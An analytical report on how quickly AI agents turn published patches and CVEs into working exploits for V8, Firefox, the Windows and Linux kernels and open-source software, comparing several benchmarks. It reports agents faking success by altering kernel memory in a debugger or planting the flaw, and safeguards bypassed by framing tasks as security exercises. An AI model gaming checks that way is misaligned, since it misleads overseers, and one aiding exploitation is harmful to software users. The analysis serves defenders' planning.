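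Lee and Brumley argue that the public models stopped because they could not reason well enough, and that more turns would not have helped. Their best evidence is that failed attempts did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. They also write that each stage takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last, but their figures contradict this. Mythos Preview needed an average of 63 turns to reach the patched code, 139 to control memory inside the sandbox and 206 to get outside it.

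Code execution in V8 also falls short of control of the victim's computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking over one browser tab, and a further sandbox normally separates the tab from the rest of the machine. ExploitBench does not measure whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of V8, which would matter a lot to a real attacker. On the build the models were given, though, some of their exploits were better than the public ones. The published exploits for one bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. It followed a plan that Lee had discussed with the person who wrote an earlier exploit and dismissed as too complicated.

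GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bugs in ExploitBench were old enough that the models may have seen write-ups of them in training. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives this concern as the reason OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved code execution 39% of the time on that test.

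The model's memory of old bugs is only one possible reason for the drop from 100% to 39%. OpenAI points out that some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution under the test's rules. The scores may also have been calculated differently. ExploitBench usually combines the best results of three attempts, while 39% looks like an average over attempts, because 39% of 20 bugs is not a whole number. The newer test still shows that the model can exploit some flaws it is unlikely to have read about. The model also found and used two zero-days during the test.

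Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports similarly mixed results from tests on real software and hardware in which the model could use known flaws or had to find new ones. The model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, labelled "Elite".

### Counting turns or counting minutes

Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns because they want to measure the model and not its provider. A cost limit would penalise models with high prices, and a time limit would penalise those whose provider was slow that day. In their data, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 both needed a little over 140 turns on average to reach the patched code, but GLM-5.1 took 31 minutes and Gemini took nearly four hours.

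Their other example is weaker. They attribute an eightfold difference in the number of turns that models took on ExploitGym to its two-hour limit. But the low figure belongs to Opus 4.7, which abandoned its attempts after 14 minutes on average. Dividing each model's calls by its running time gives about 5.4 calls a minute for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GLM-5.1. At those rates, a time limit would still have given GPT-5.5 more than twice as many turns as GLM-5.1, but not eight times as many.

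Turn limits distort results too. Some models write about three times as much per turn as others, and a model that works in many small steps runs out of turns sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on OpenAI's test with recent V8 bugs under the 300-turn limit, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI calls the lower score an artifact of the limit. Turns are a fairer unit than time for comparing how well models reason, but a defender deciding how soon to install a patch needs to know how many minutes or hours an exploit takes. That time should include any delay from a slow provider, since attackers would face it as well.

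The Chinese company Z.ai took an approach in between when it tested its open-weight model GLM-5.3. The footnotes to *GLM-5.3*, the model's documentation, report ExploitGym results under limits of two and six hours, measured in adjusted time rather than clock time. Z.ai rescaled the time each model spent generating text, using published speeds of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3, 40 for the rival model Kimi K3 and 47 for Qwen3.8-Max, then added the time spent running tools.

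The footnote gives no formula and can be read in two ways. The commentary *GLM-5.3*, from the Italian technology company noze, takes it to mean that every model had the same token allowance. Z.ai may instead have calculated how long each model's output would have taken at its published speed. Two hours of pure text generation would then allow GLM-5.3 about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000, so the faster model would still have an advantage. On either reading, a result labelled "two hours" could have taken more or less time in the laboratory.

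| Model | Solved within "two hours" | Solved within "six hours" | Share of the six-hour total reached in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 130 | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 36 | 70 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 247 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 216 | 293 | 74% |

These counts are based on 869 of the 898 tasks. Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models it tested itself, and noze warns that the figures for the others come from elsewhere. Results sometimes differ between laboratories. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 34% of the tasks within six hours in these results, while OpenAI reports 30.3% with no limit.

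Even allowing for such differences, the three strongest models in the table achieved most of their six-hour successes in the first two hours. GLM-5.3 solved 12% of the tasks in its nominal two hours. In May, Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, had solved 17.5% in two real hours. An open-weight model was therefore close to the previous spring's best result by the end of August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

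### A smaller engine and several mitigations

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan published an experiment in which agents did much better. *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes how he gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his agents had found the flaw, and there was no public exploit to remember or look up. He set six scenarios with different goals and combinations of mitigations. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits.

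Most of the challenges took less than an hour. Heelan ran each agent ten times and allowed each run 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a file even though Heelan had removed QuickJS's file functions and several mitigations restricted what memory it could execute and where the program could jump. GPT-5.2 needed just over three hours and 50 million tokens, for about $50. Because four agents worked on the problem in parallel, Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150.

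QuickJS cannot normally open a network connection, so in some scenarios a connection from its machine proved that the exploit had worked. An agent can run a check like this thousands of times without human help, which Heelan thinks makes exploit development unusually easy to automate. He expects attackers' output to become limited by how many tokens they can afford rather than how many skilled people they employ.

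The result is consistent with ExploitGym, even though the newer Opus 4.6 solved only 15 of 898 tasks there with mitigations off. Heelan tested a single flaw that turned out to be exploitable, and each agent had ten tries at it. QuickJS is also far simpler than a browser engine. Heelan says that it has at most a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox, and that success on it does not prove agents could do the same there. His agents got past the mitigations through known gaps, as the ExploitGym agents did. Agents can evidently exploit a suitable flaw in a small program in less than an hour even with mitigations on, while six hours with mitigations off were not enough for many flaws in ExploitGym.

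### A whole network in five hours

In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published results from a much longer task, set in a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built the network without deliberately planting a way in, so the agent had to find its own route and follow it to the end. The design had been through a security review, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April the best model had only just managed a small, weakly defended network.

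The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, is evidently based on that run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the agent a head start.

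The five hours on Zero Energy cover a whole intrusion, including exploring the network and moving from one machine to the next. An exploit within that time could have taken ten minutes or most of the run, so the figure is not comparable to ExploitGym's 54.7 minutes as a measure of how quickly an agent exploits a single flaw.

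## From a published patch to a working exploit

The agents in ExploitGym started with an input that already triggered the flaw. An attacker targeting a newly patched program often has only the old version, the new version and a short advisory, and has to find the flaw by comparing them. Researchers have timed agents on this task with patches for Linux, Firefox and Windows. In some experiments the agent only had to crash the program, while in the most demanding one it had to build a web page that steals a file from anyone who opens it.

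### Patch diffing with and without source code

The comparison is easy for open-source software because anyone can look in the code repository to see which lines a fix added or removed. Suppose a fix adds a line rejecting any length above 256. The old version must have accepted greater lengths, which probably let some later line read or write past the end of a 256-byte block. The fix does not show how an outsider could get such a length to that later line, which may sit behind many layers of other code. An agent has to trace the program backwards from there to find an input that reaches the line, then test the input and revise it if nothing happens.

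Closed-source vendors release only the compiled program, which is machine instructions without the variable names, types and structure that make source code readable. An analyst runs the program through a decompiler to reconstruct approximate source code. A diffing tool then matches the functions in the old and new versions and lists those that differ. Many of the differences may be unrelated to security, so the analyst still has to work out which function contained the flaw.

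This work now also happens outside published experiments. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them.

### Why a fix can be public before the update

Outsiders normally cannot diff a patch for closed-source software until the vendor ships the update. In an open-source project, the fix usually appears in the public repository before the developers build, test and release the new version. For the Firefox flaws that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from public fix to release was 19 days. Mozilla has since tried to shorten this gap with weekly updates.

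Linux fixes can take longer to reach users because they pass through several organisations. According to *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a fix first enters the main development branch, then developers copy it into the long-term versions of the kernel, and distributions such as Ubuntu and Android copy it into their own kernels. This often takes dozens of days. Some fixes have taken more than half a year because someone overlooked them, and anyone could read them during that time.

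Mozilla tries to make its fixes less informative to attackers. It describes them in the repository as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of an experiment discussed below. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla restricts access to the bug report until most users have updated. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) adds that Mozilla has resumed withholding regression tests, the tests developers write for a fix, until the patch ships.

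But there are many more fixes to study. Since Firefox's developers began using frontier AI models to find bugs in February 2026, they have shipped more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025, according to Antipov.

An attacker may not need the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose agents found an exploitable flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch. This is a single case, and a maintainer may know better than most attackers where the agents should look.

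### From a patch to a crash in the Linux kernel

Pu and colleagues measured how often an agent can turn a patch into a proof of concept (PoC). Their system, K-Repro, receives only the identifier of a fix in the Linux repository. A conventional script builds the kernel from just before the fix and starts it in a virtual machine. The agent then reads the code, writes and runs test programs, and inspects the kernel with a debugger. It had no internet access and up to ten hours per flaw.

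The sample consisted of 100 flaws from KernelCTF, a Google competition in which people demonstrate exploits for the Linux kernel. In a single run, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of them. Successful attempts took 12 minutes and cost $2.49 on average, and the slowest took 34 minutes. Failed attempts averaged 29 minutes and $5.96. Including failed attempts, each reproduced flaw took about 35 minutes of agent time and cost about $7.

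The ten-hour limit made no difference to this model, since even its longest failure ended after 71 minutes. Repeating the attempts helped a little. A second run reproduced 52 flaws, including seven that the first had missed, so the model had reproduced 63 at least once. A third attempt at the remaining flaws added one more, and the researchers got no new successes after that. This model therefore could not reproduce about a third of the sample, at least with these tools.

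Failed attempts usually reached the relevant code. In 29 of them, the agent had set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at chosen lines, and the kernel reached at least one every time. Making the code misbehave was harder. The model reproduced only seven of 24 race conditions, compared with 49 of the 76 other flaws. Of those 76, it reproduced 13 of 15 in which the kernel accesses memory out of bounds, but only 36 of 60 in which the kernel uses or frees memory it has already released. To trigger the latter kind, the agent has to work out when the kernel creates and destroys each object.

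An uninformative description of a fix seems to make the flaw harder to reproduce without preventing it. In the study, the model reproduced six of the 13 flaws whose fixes came with no acknowledgement of a bug, 44 of the 79 whose fixes acknowledged one without explaining how to trigger it, and six of the eight whose fixes included the steps. The smallest groups are too small for exact comparisons. K-Repro was also given the right fix, whereas an attacker watching the repository would have to pick it out from all the other changes. An uninformative description probably protects more in that case.

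Pu and colleagues measured whether agents could reproduce a flaw, not whether they could exploit it. They counted any kernel crash as a success, though for the main run they checked by hand that the crash occurred at the right flaw. In four cases, the agent tried to fake a crash by using the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions, and they counted these as failures. The 12 minutes may be only a small part of the time an exploit takes. In ExploitGym, where agents were given an input that triggered the flaw, the best model in May 2026 exploited 11% of the kernel flaws within two hours.

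Newer models get further. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel flaws and developed 948 working privilege-escalation exploits (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). If all 948 exploits came from the reproduced flaws, the model exploited 55% of the flaws it reproduced. Calculating its speed or its success rate for patches would require knowing how long it worked and how many flaws it tried.

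### Eighteen patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine

Xiao and colleagues timed the whole route from patch to exploit, first on SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. They used 18 security fixes, 15 from Firefox 148 (February 2026) and three from Firefox 149 (March). The agents worked from the code change and the old and new versions of the engine, both built with a checker that detects illegal memory accesses. The researchers withheld the developers' regression test, the text of the advisory, the original reporter's input for demonstrating the bug, and everything else in the restricted bug report. Six Anthropic models each had three trials per flaw, or 54 trials per model.

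Claude Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 flaws. The fastest took about 12 minutes, 13 were done within 40 minutes, and the last took roughly three hours. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11, in about twice the time Mythos Preview needed for its first 13. Opus 4.5, the weakest model, produced two.

Three trials are too few to show whether an agent can trigger a flaw every time or just got lucky, so Xiao and colleagues ran three of the models another 50 times on each flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 trials on seven of the 18 flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. A perfect score over 50 trials suggests a true success rate of at least about 94%, so an attacker with Mythos Preview could have relied on a single attempt for each of those seven. For most of the flaws, an attacker with Opus 4.8 would have needed several attempts to be confident of success.

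The agents then had three more trials to turn each PoC into an exploit. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, including the time for the PoC, and produced eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each, and the remaining two models none. The models differed much more on exploits than on PoCs. Mythos Preview exploited more than half of the flaws it could trigger, while Opus 4.8 exploited two of 11.

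These exploits worked against the engine running by itself, not against the full browser, whose sandbox an attacker would still have to escape.

Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview would have had its first exploit within an hour of Mozilla publishing the fix, 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. This timing is a reconstruction, because they tested the agents only on fixes that had been public for at least 90 days. It also assumes that the attacker already knew which change to look at, so the hour does not include time spent searching for it. The researchers gave the agents a known security fix with its severity rating, whereas an attacker in February would have seen an ordinary-looking change among many others.

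### Windows without source code

The second experiment used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel from January and February 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoff. All of them allow privilege escalation, which the researchers chose because software can check for it. The agents received the old and new compiled files, Microsoft's public debug symbols (which match addresses to function names), a decompiled copy of the old version, a list of the differences between the two versions, and the advisory. They could test their programs from a limited account on a live machine running the vulnerable version of Windows. The researchers had configured this machine to crash as soon as a program triggered a memory bug, so the agents had less trouble with silent failures than they would have on an ordinary computer.

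Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 18 of the 21 flaws. It produced the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200, or roughly $120 each. Opus 4.8 produced 15, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 produced 13 each. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) calls the 31-minute result a "proof-of-concept exploit", but it only triggered a crash.

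Mythos Preview also achieved full privilege escalation on eight of the flaws. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each, and Axios reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. No other model achieved full privilege escalation. In several trials Opus 4.8 could read and write kernel memory and had obtained a leaked address, which is most of what an exploit needs, but it failed to combine them.

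The lack of source code for Windows made less difference than one might expect. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 21 Windows flaws (38%) and eight of the 18 Firefox flaws (44%), and it produced PoCs for a larger share of the Windows flaws. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because only the Windows agents had the advisory. The samples are also small. Even if the flaws were random draws, the 95% confidence intervals for the exploit rates would be 18% to 62% for Windows and 22% to 69% for Firefox.

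Anthropic was testing its own models, with safeguards off and with graders it had built. To guard against false successes, the researchers recompiled each Windows exploit and ran it on a fresh machine, and a language model then checked for cheating and for exploits that used a different bug. But outsiders could not simply repeat the runs, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

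### How many agents the totals assume

The 40 minutes in "13 PoCs within 40 minutes" must be the time for the thirteenth-fastest flaw alone, not the total for one agent working through 13 patches. The fastest PoC took 12 minutes, so 13 in a row would have taken at least 156. The Windows figures work the same way. Each of the 18 PoCs took at least 31 minutes, so one agent would have needed over nine hours, not six, to produce them one after another.

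The 12-hour figure for the eight Firefox exploits is again the time for the slowest exploit, because Xiao and colleagues timed each flaw separately and then ranked the times. The figure alone doesn't show this, since eight exploits of about an hour each would also fit into 12 hours.

| Mythos Preview's task | Flaws solved | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine, PoC | 14 of 18 | about 12 minutes | about 3 hours |
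| Firefox engine, exploit | 8 of 18 | just under 1 hour | about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel, PoC | 18 of 21 | 31 minutes | within 6 hours |
| Windows kernel, privilege escalation | 8 of 21 | – | about 5.7 hours |

All of the totals therefore assume that work on every flaw began at the same moment. They also use the fastest of three trials, so an attacker would need three agents per flaw to match them, or 54 at once for the Firefox PoCs. A single agent that ran only the fastest successful trial for each flaw would have needed between 5.6 and 11.2 hours, instead of three hours, for the 14 Firefox PoCs. In practice it would have needed longer, because it would also have spent time on failed attempts.

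An attacker can rent many copies of a model at once, so the parallel times are realistic for anyone who can pay. The best-of-three times are also realistic, because an attacker can stop as soon as one agent succeeds, but the attacker still has to pay for the other trials.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that a lone operator can turn "a month's worth of patches into working exploits in a single afternoon". The speed is about right if the agents run in parallel. Even with the two hours the researchers spent preparing the Windows files, the slowest escalation would have taken less than eight hours. But Mythos Preview failed to exploit 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, so the claim about a month's worth of patches is too strong.

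### A test of Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's advisories estimate how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, which administrators can use to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated exploitation as unlikely or less likely for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and five of the other seven. The ratings evidently did not predict which flaws the agent could trigger, although seven flaws are too few to conclude that the lower-rated ones are easier.

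The ratings concern exploitation, however, and a flaw can be easy to trigger but hard to exploit. Mythos Preview provided better evidence against them by achieving privilege escalation on one flaw with the lowest rating, "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues say that Microsoft calibrates its ratings to human researchers and may have to change them as capable models spread. That seems reasonable, but a single exploit does not refute a rating of "unlikely". A proper test would compare the share of flaws exploited at each rating across many more flaws. It would also have to consider what real attackers do, because they may ignore an exploitable flaw that would gain them little.

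### An open-weight model against the whole browser

Anthropic's Firefox agents were told which change to study, and they attacked the engine in isolation. An experiment at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, removed both simplifications. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe asking the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it and send the file to the attacker. The user would not have to download or approve anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords, or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

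Researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the public information available on the day that version was released. According to KIberblick, the researchers told it only to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release, and the model then worked without further help. It recognised which changes fixed security flaws and chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

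GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, out of a limit of 48, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version at commercial prices. GLM-5.3 took longer than Mythos Preview, but it had more to do. In one attempt it identified a fix for a memory bug and developed a way to read and change memory inside the browser, but Firefox's protections still blocked access to the file. It then added several more stages, diagnosing crashes and abandoning approaches that failed, until opening the page was enough to give access to the file.

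The $1,000 per successful attack does not include earlier work. In all, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The six successful attacks make up about 6% of that. An attacker could skip the offline environment and work on the real internet, but would probably also have to pay for some trial and error.

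To attack the most recent versions, the model needed a separate, unpublished vulnerability (a zero-day) as well as the patched one (an N-day). According to KIberblick, the model found the zero-day again in every attempt. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make further attacks of this kind harder.

The six successes are not independent, because a single zero-day helped with several of them. The six versions also came out within about six weeks, so they must have had most of their code in common. The six-out-of-six figure counts versions rather than attempts, so it does not show how often an attempt succeeds.

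Because an attacker needs a chain of flaws, Mozilla could help defend the browser by publishing fixes for its different layers of protection at different times. An attacker who studies the latest fixes should then find only part of a chain and have to discover the rest independently. Antipov reports that Mozilla plans to do this but has not announced when. GLM-5.3 repeatedly found the zero-day, which suggests that the plan would slow such attacks but not always stop them.

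In Epoch's experiment, the researchers described the task to the model as a security exercise, and neither the model nor any of the companies hosting it refused. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in cyber tasks and puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models.

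Epoch also spent about another $100,000 trying GLM-5.3 on Chrome and got no comparable attack. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Other groups have since attacked Chrome with stronger models. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build an exploit chain of three Chrome bugs in six days, which achieved code execution on Windows (The Hacker News, *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain*, 2026). Anthropic says that one of its unreleased models built five working chains in laboratory tests (The Hacker News, *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws*, 2026). The targets included Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux.

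## What share of real vulnerabilities can be exploited within hours

The attacks on Firefox, Windows and Chrome show that agents can exploit some heavily defended software. But researchers chose those targets, so the results are a poor guide to a typical newly published vulnerability. Two much larger tests are a better guide. In one, agents reproduced 51% of 841 published vulnerabilities. In the other, they produced what the testers call working exploits for 72% of 3,029. A typical success took less than 20 minutes in both tests.

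These results suggest that agents can exploit most vulnerabilities well within an hour. But both samples consist largely of open-source software, and in the smaller test, a program that only crashed the target could count as a success.

### Most of which vulnerabilities

"Most vulnerabilities" could mean most CVE records. The US government's database tracked more than 40,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, and Lbath and colleagues found that new records in 2026 were at 2.3 times the 2025 level. No published test of agents appears to use a random sample of these records, many of which concern commercial products that a researcher would have to buy and configure before testing.

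It could also mean most of the severe vulnerabilities. In the new records that Lbath and colleagues studied, the share rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. A high rating mostly reflects the damage an attack could do and the access it requires, and doesn't measure how long the exploit takes to write.

Flaws that an attacker can reach over a network are the most urgent for many defenders, because the attacker doesn't need an account on the machine or a victim who opens something. Most of the web flaws that agents exploit quickly are of this kind, but the Windows and Linux privilege-escalation flaws are not.

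Attackers use far fewer flaws than there are CVE records. The company VulnCheck counted roughly 200 that came under attack within 31 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. An agent's success rate on these flaws might be much higher or lower than its rate on CVE records overall.

### Half of 841 open-source flaws

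Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) tested CVE-Genie, a team of AI agents, on 841 vulnerabilities published between June 2024 and May 2025. Starting from a CVE number, the system downloaded the vulnerable software, collected the description and any public patch or advisory, and installed the software in a virtual machine. It then wrote an exploit and a second program to check that the exploit worked. Other agents reviewed each stage, because the agents doing the work sometimes built a mock version of the software or planted the vulnerability themselves.

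CVE-Genie reproduced 428 flaws, or 51% of those it attempted. Each flaw got up to three runs, each limited to 45 minutes and $5. In preliminary tests, successful runs took 18 minutes and cost about $2 on average, including installation and checking. The full test cost an average of $2.77 per flaw. If that average includes failures, each reproduced flaw cost about $5.44.

The sample is narrow. Web applications and libraries account for 72% of it, and memory-safety flaws for only 3%. Ullah and colleagues say they included every CVE from that year with publicly available source code, but 841 CVEs is only about 2% of a year's records, which looks low for all the flaws in open-source software. They argue the sample is representative because it has the same share of common weakness types as the full catalogue (55%) and nearly the same share of flaws without a public PoC, but neither figure measures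 how hard the flaws are to exploit.

The test for success was also easier to pass than the ones in the browser and Windows experiments, because CVE-Genie only had to produce the effect described in the CVE record. One record concerns a Python library that crashes when it receives deeply nested text, so crashing the library was enough, even though that is a PoC and not an exploit. Other successes did let CVE-Genie do something it was not permitted to do. For a flaw in a web application called Lunary, the checking program created a dataset, CVE-Genie's exploit deleted it without logging in, and the checking program confirmed that it was gone.

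About half of the flaws already had a public PoC that the agents could copy. Ullah and colleagues report that 46% of the flaws CVE-Genie reproduced had no public PoC. An earlier version of the paper, *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), gave 54%, but its breakdown by flaw type fits 46% better. Among the 25 most common types in that breakdown, CVE-Genie reproduced roughly 56% of the flaws with a public PoC and 43% of those without one. The difference was much larger for some types, such as login-bypass flaws, where it reproduced all four with a PoC and four of the 11 without.

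CVE-Genie's agents may nevertheless have written correct exploits more often than the reported rate suggests. Ullah and colleagues checked random samples of 50 successes and 50 failures by hand. All the successes were genuine, but in 12 of the failures the reviewing agents had rejected a correct exploit for lack of evidence. If the same share of all 413 failures were mistakes, the true success rate would be about 63%. Allowing for the small sample, it could be between 57% and 70%.

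Many other failures had little to do with exploitation. On 198 flaws, CVE-Genie ran out of time or money in every run, and in about 65 of these cases it ran out of money while still installing the software. It never installed the forum software Discourse, for example, because its agents could not open the website with the instructions. An attacker targeting a server that is already running would not have this problem.

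CVE-Genie's success varied with the kind of software. According to the earlier version, it reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries, 45% in web applications and 18% in desktop programs. The figure for libraries probably overstates the danger, since an attacker would still have to find an application that passes hostile input to the library.

### A vendor's 72%

The larger test comes from Quantro Security, which sells automated security products. *The $3 Exploit* (press release, 21 July 2026) reports that the company's agents attempted 3,029 published CVEs and produced a "verified, working exploit" for 2,183 of them. Successful exploits took a median of 11 minutes from when the agent received the vulnerability, and the median computing cost was $2.83. These medians apparently exclude the 846 failures, so they do not show how long an attacker would spend on a flaw that may turn out to be too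 hard to exploit.

The press release omits how Quantro chose the 3,029 flaws, which model it used and how many attempts each flaw got. Callahan (2026), in a news analysis also called *The $3 Exploit*, describes the dataset as heavy on open-source software and limited to flaws that researchers could reproduce in containers, which are isolated packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. If Quantro excluded software it could not install, that would explain part of its lead over CVE-Genie, whose results counted failed installations as failures. Newer models may explain some of the rest, since Quantro ran its test in spring 2026 and CVE-Genie used OpenAI models from early 2025.

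Callahan reports that Quantro specified a visible sign of success before each attempt. The sign had to appear when the exploit ran on the vulnerable version, but not when it ran on the patched version or when the input was harmless. These checks rule out many false successes, but a crash could presumably count as the sign. Quantro uses both "working exploit" and "PoC exploit" for the same results.

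Quantro also reports that the security company Loginsoft independently verified the work, and Callahan says Loginsoft checked 998 individual results. But Loginsoft was Quantro's partner in the study and supplied some of the data, so it was not a fully independent reviewer.

Quantro argues that its agents most easily exploited the flaws that defenders are told to ignore. It points out that 89% of the exploited flaws were absent from CISA's exploited-vulnerability catalogue, and that 73% had a low score in a widely used system for predicting attacks. But most vulnerabilities are absent from the catalogue, and most have low scores. The press release doesn't compare the exploited flaws with those the agents failed to exploit, so it doesn't show that flaws outside the catalogue or with low scores are easier for agents.

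Quantro's sample seems to contain far more flaws of interest to attackers than a random sample would. Of the exploited flaws, 250 (11%) were in CISA's catalogue, and these make up at least 8% of everything Quantro tested. For comparison, the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 40 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the second quarter of 2026, against 8,539 new CVEs rated high or critical, a ratio of about 0.5%.

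### The results side by side

The other tests have stricter criteria for success, and most use harder targets. The ExploitBench, Firefox and Windows results are from Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test and result | Target | Input given | Mitigations | Time allowed | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues: 428 of 841 (51%) | open-source software, mainly web applications and libraries | description and source code; patch, advisory and PoC where public | rarely relevant | 45 minutes per run, up to three runs | the effect described in the CVE record, including a crash |
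| Quantro Security: 2,183 of 3,029 (72%) | mainly open-source software that runs in a container | the published vulnerability | – | – | a sign specified in advance, on the unpatched version only |
| ExploitGym, Mythos Preview: 157 of 898 (17.5%) | userspace programs, V8, Linux kernel | source code, description, triggering input | off | two hours, one attempt | code execution through the intended flaw |
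| ExploitGym, all runs combined: 239 of 898 (27%) | same | same | off | two hours for seven models, plus six hours for two of them | same |
| *ExploitBench*: 18 of 41 (44%) | V8 | patch and description | on | 300 turns, three attempts | code execution in the engine |
| Firefox: 8 of 18 (44%) | Firefox's JavaScript engine | code change, severity rating, old and new versions | no browser sandbox | token limit, best of three; slowest success about 12 hours | code execution in the engine, on the old version only |
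| Windows: 8 of 21 (38%) | Windows kernel | old and new compiled files, list of differences, advisory | live machine | slowest success about 5.7 hours | full privilege escalation |

Agents exploited more than half of the vulnerabilities only in the two broad samples, which have the easiest targets and the loosest criteria for success. The true share for harder flaws may still be half or more, because the tests overstate the rates in some ways and understate them in others.

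### Why the rates may be too high

Severe and valuable bugs are over-represented in these benchmarks. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each bug in ExploitBench, so skilled people already consider them worth exploiting. In ExploitGym, agents succeeded more often on V8 bugs reported by people than on those found by automated testing. Wang, Schiller and colleagues think this is because people tend to report more serious bugs. Agents would probably exploit a smaller share of ordinary crashes.

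ExploitGym also gave models an input that triggers each bug, and the other tests suggest how much this helps a strong model. Working from patches, Mythos Preview failed to trigger four of 41 bugs in ExploitBench, three of 21 in Windows and four of 18 in Firefox. Without the supplied input, it would therefore have failed to trigger perhaps a tenth to a fifth of ExploitGym's bugs. Weaker models would have failed to trigger many more.

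Mitigations matter more. With them on, Mythos Preview succeeded on only 5% of the benchmark. Its 157 successes without them may be a slight overcount, because the AI judge that decided whether it had used the intended flaw wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits of unrelated bugs in an audit.

Best-of-three scoring raises the results for ExploitBench, Firefox and Windows. All the tests on hardened targets also ran without the safeguards that ordinary customers face. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched OpenAI's normal filters back on, GPT-5.5 could not complete any exploits with the standard instructions. These filters matter less now that open-weight models can build browser exploits.

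### Why the rates may be too low

ExploitGym's main result is based on a single two-hour attempt per flaw, and some of Mythos Preview's exploits needed more time. The agents had no tools designed for exploit development. Even without the providers' filters, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks and GLM-5.1 refused 23.

Counting only exploits of the intended flaw also lowers the rate. That is the right rule for judging how dangerous a particular vulnerability is, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. Mythos Preview took control of 226 of the 898 targets, or 25%, when exploits of any flaw are counted.

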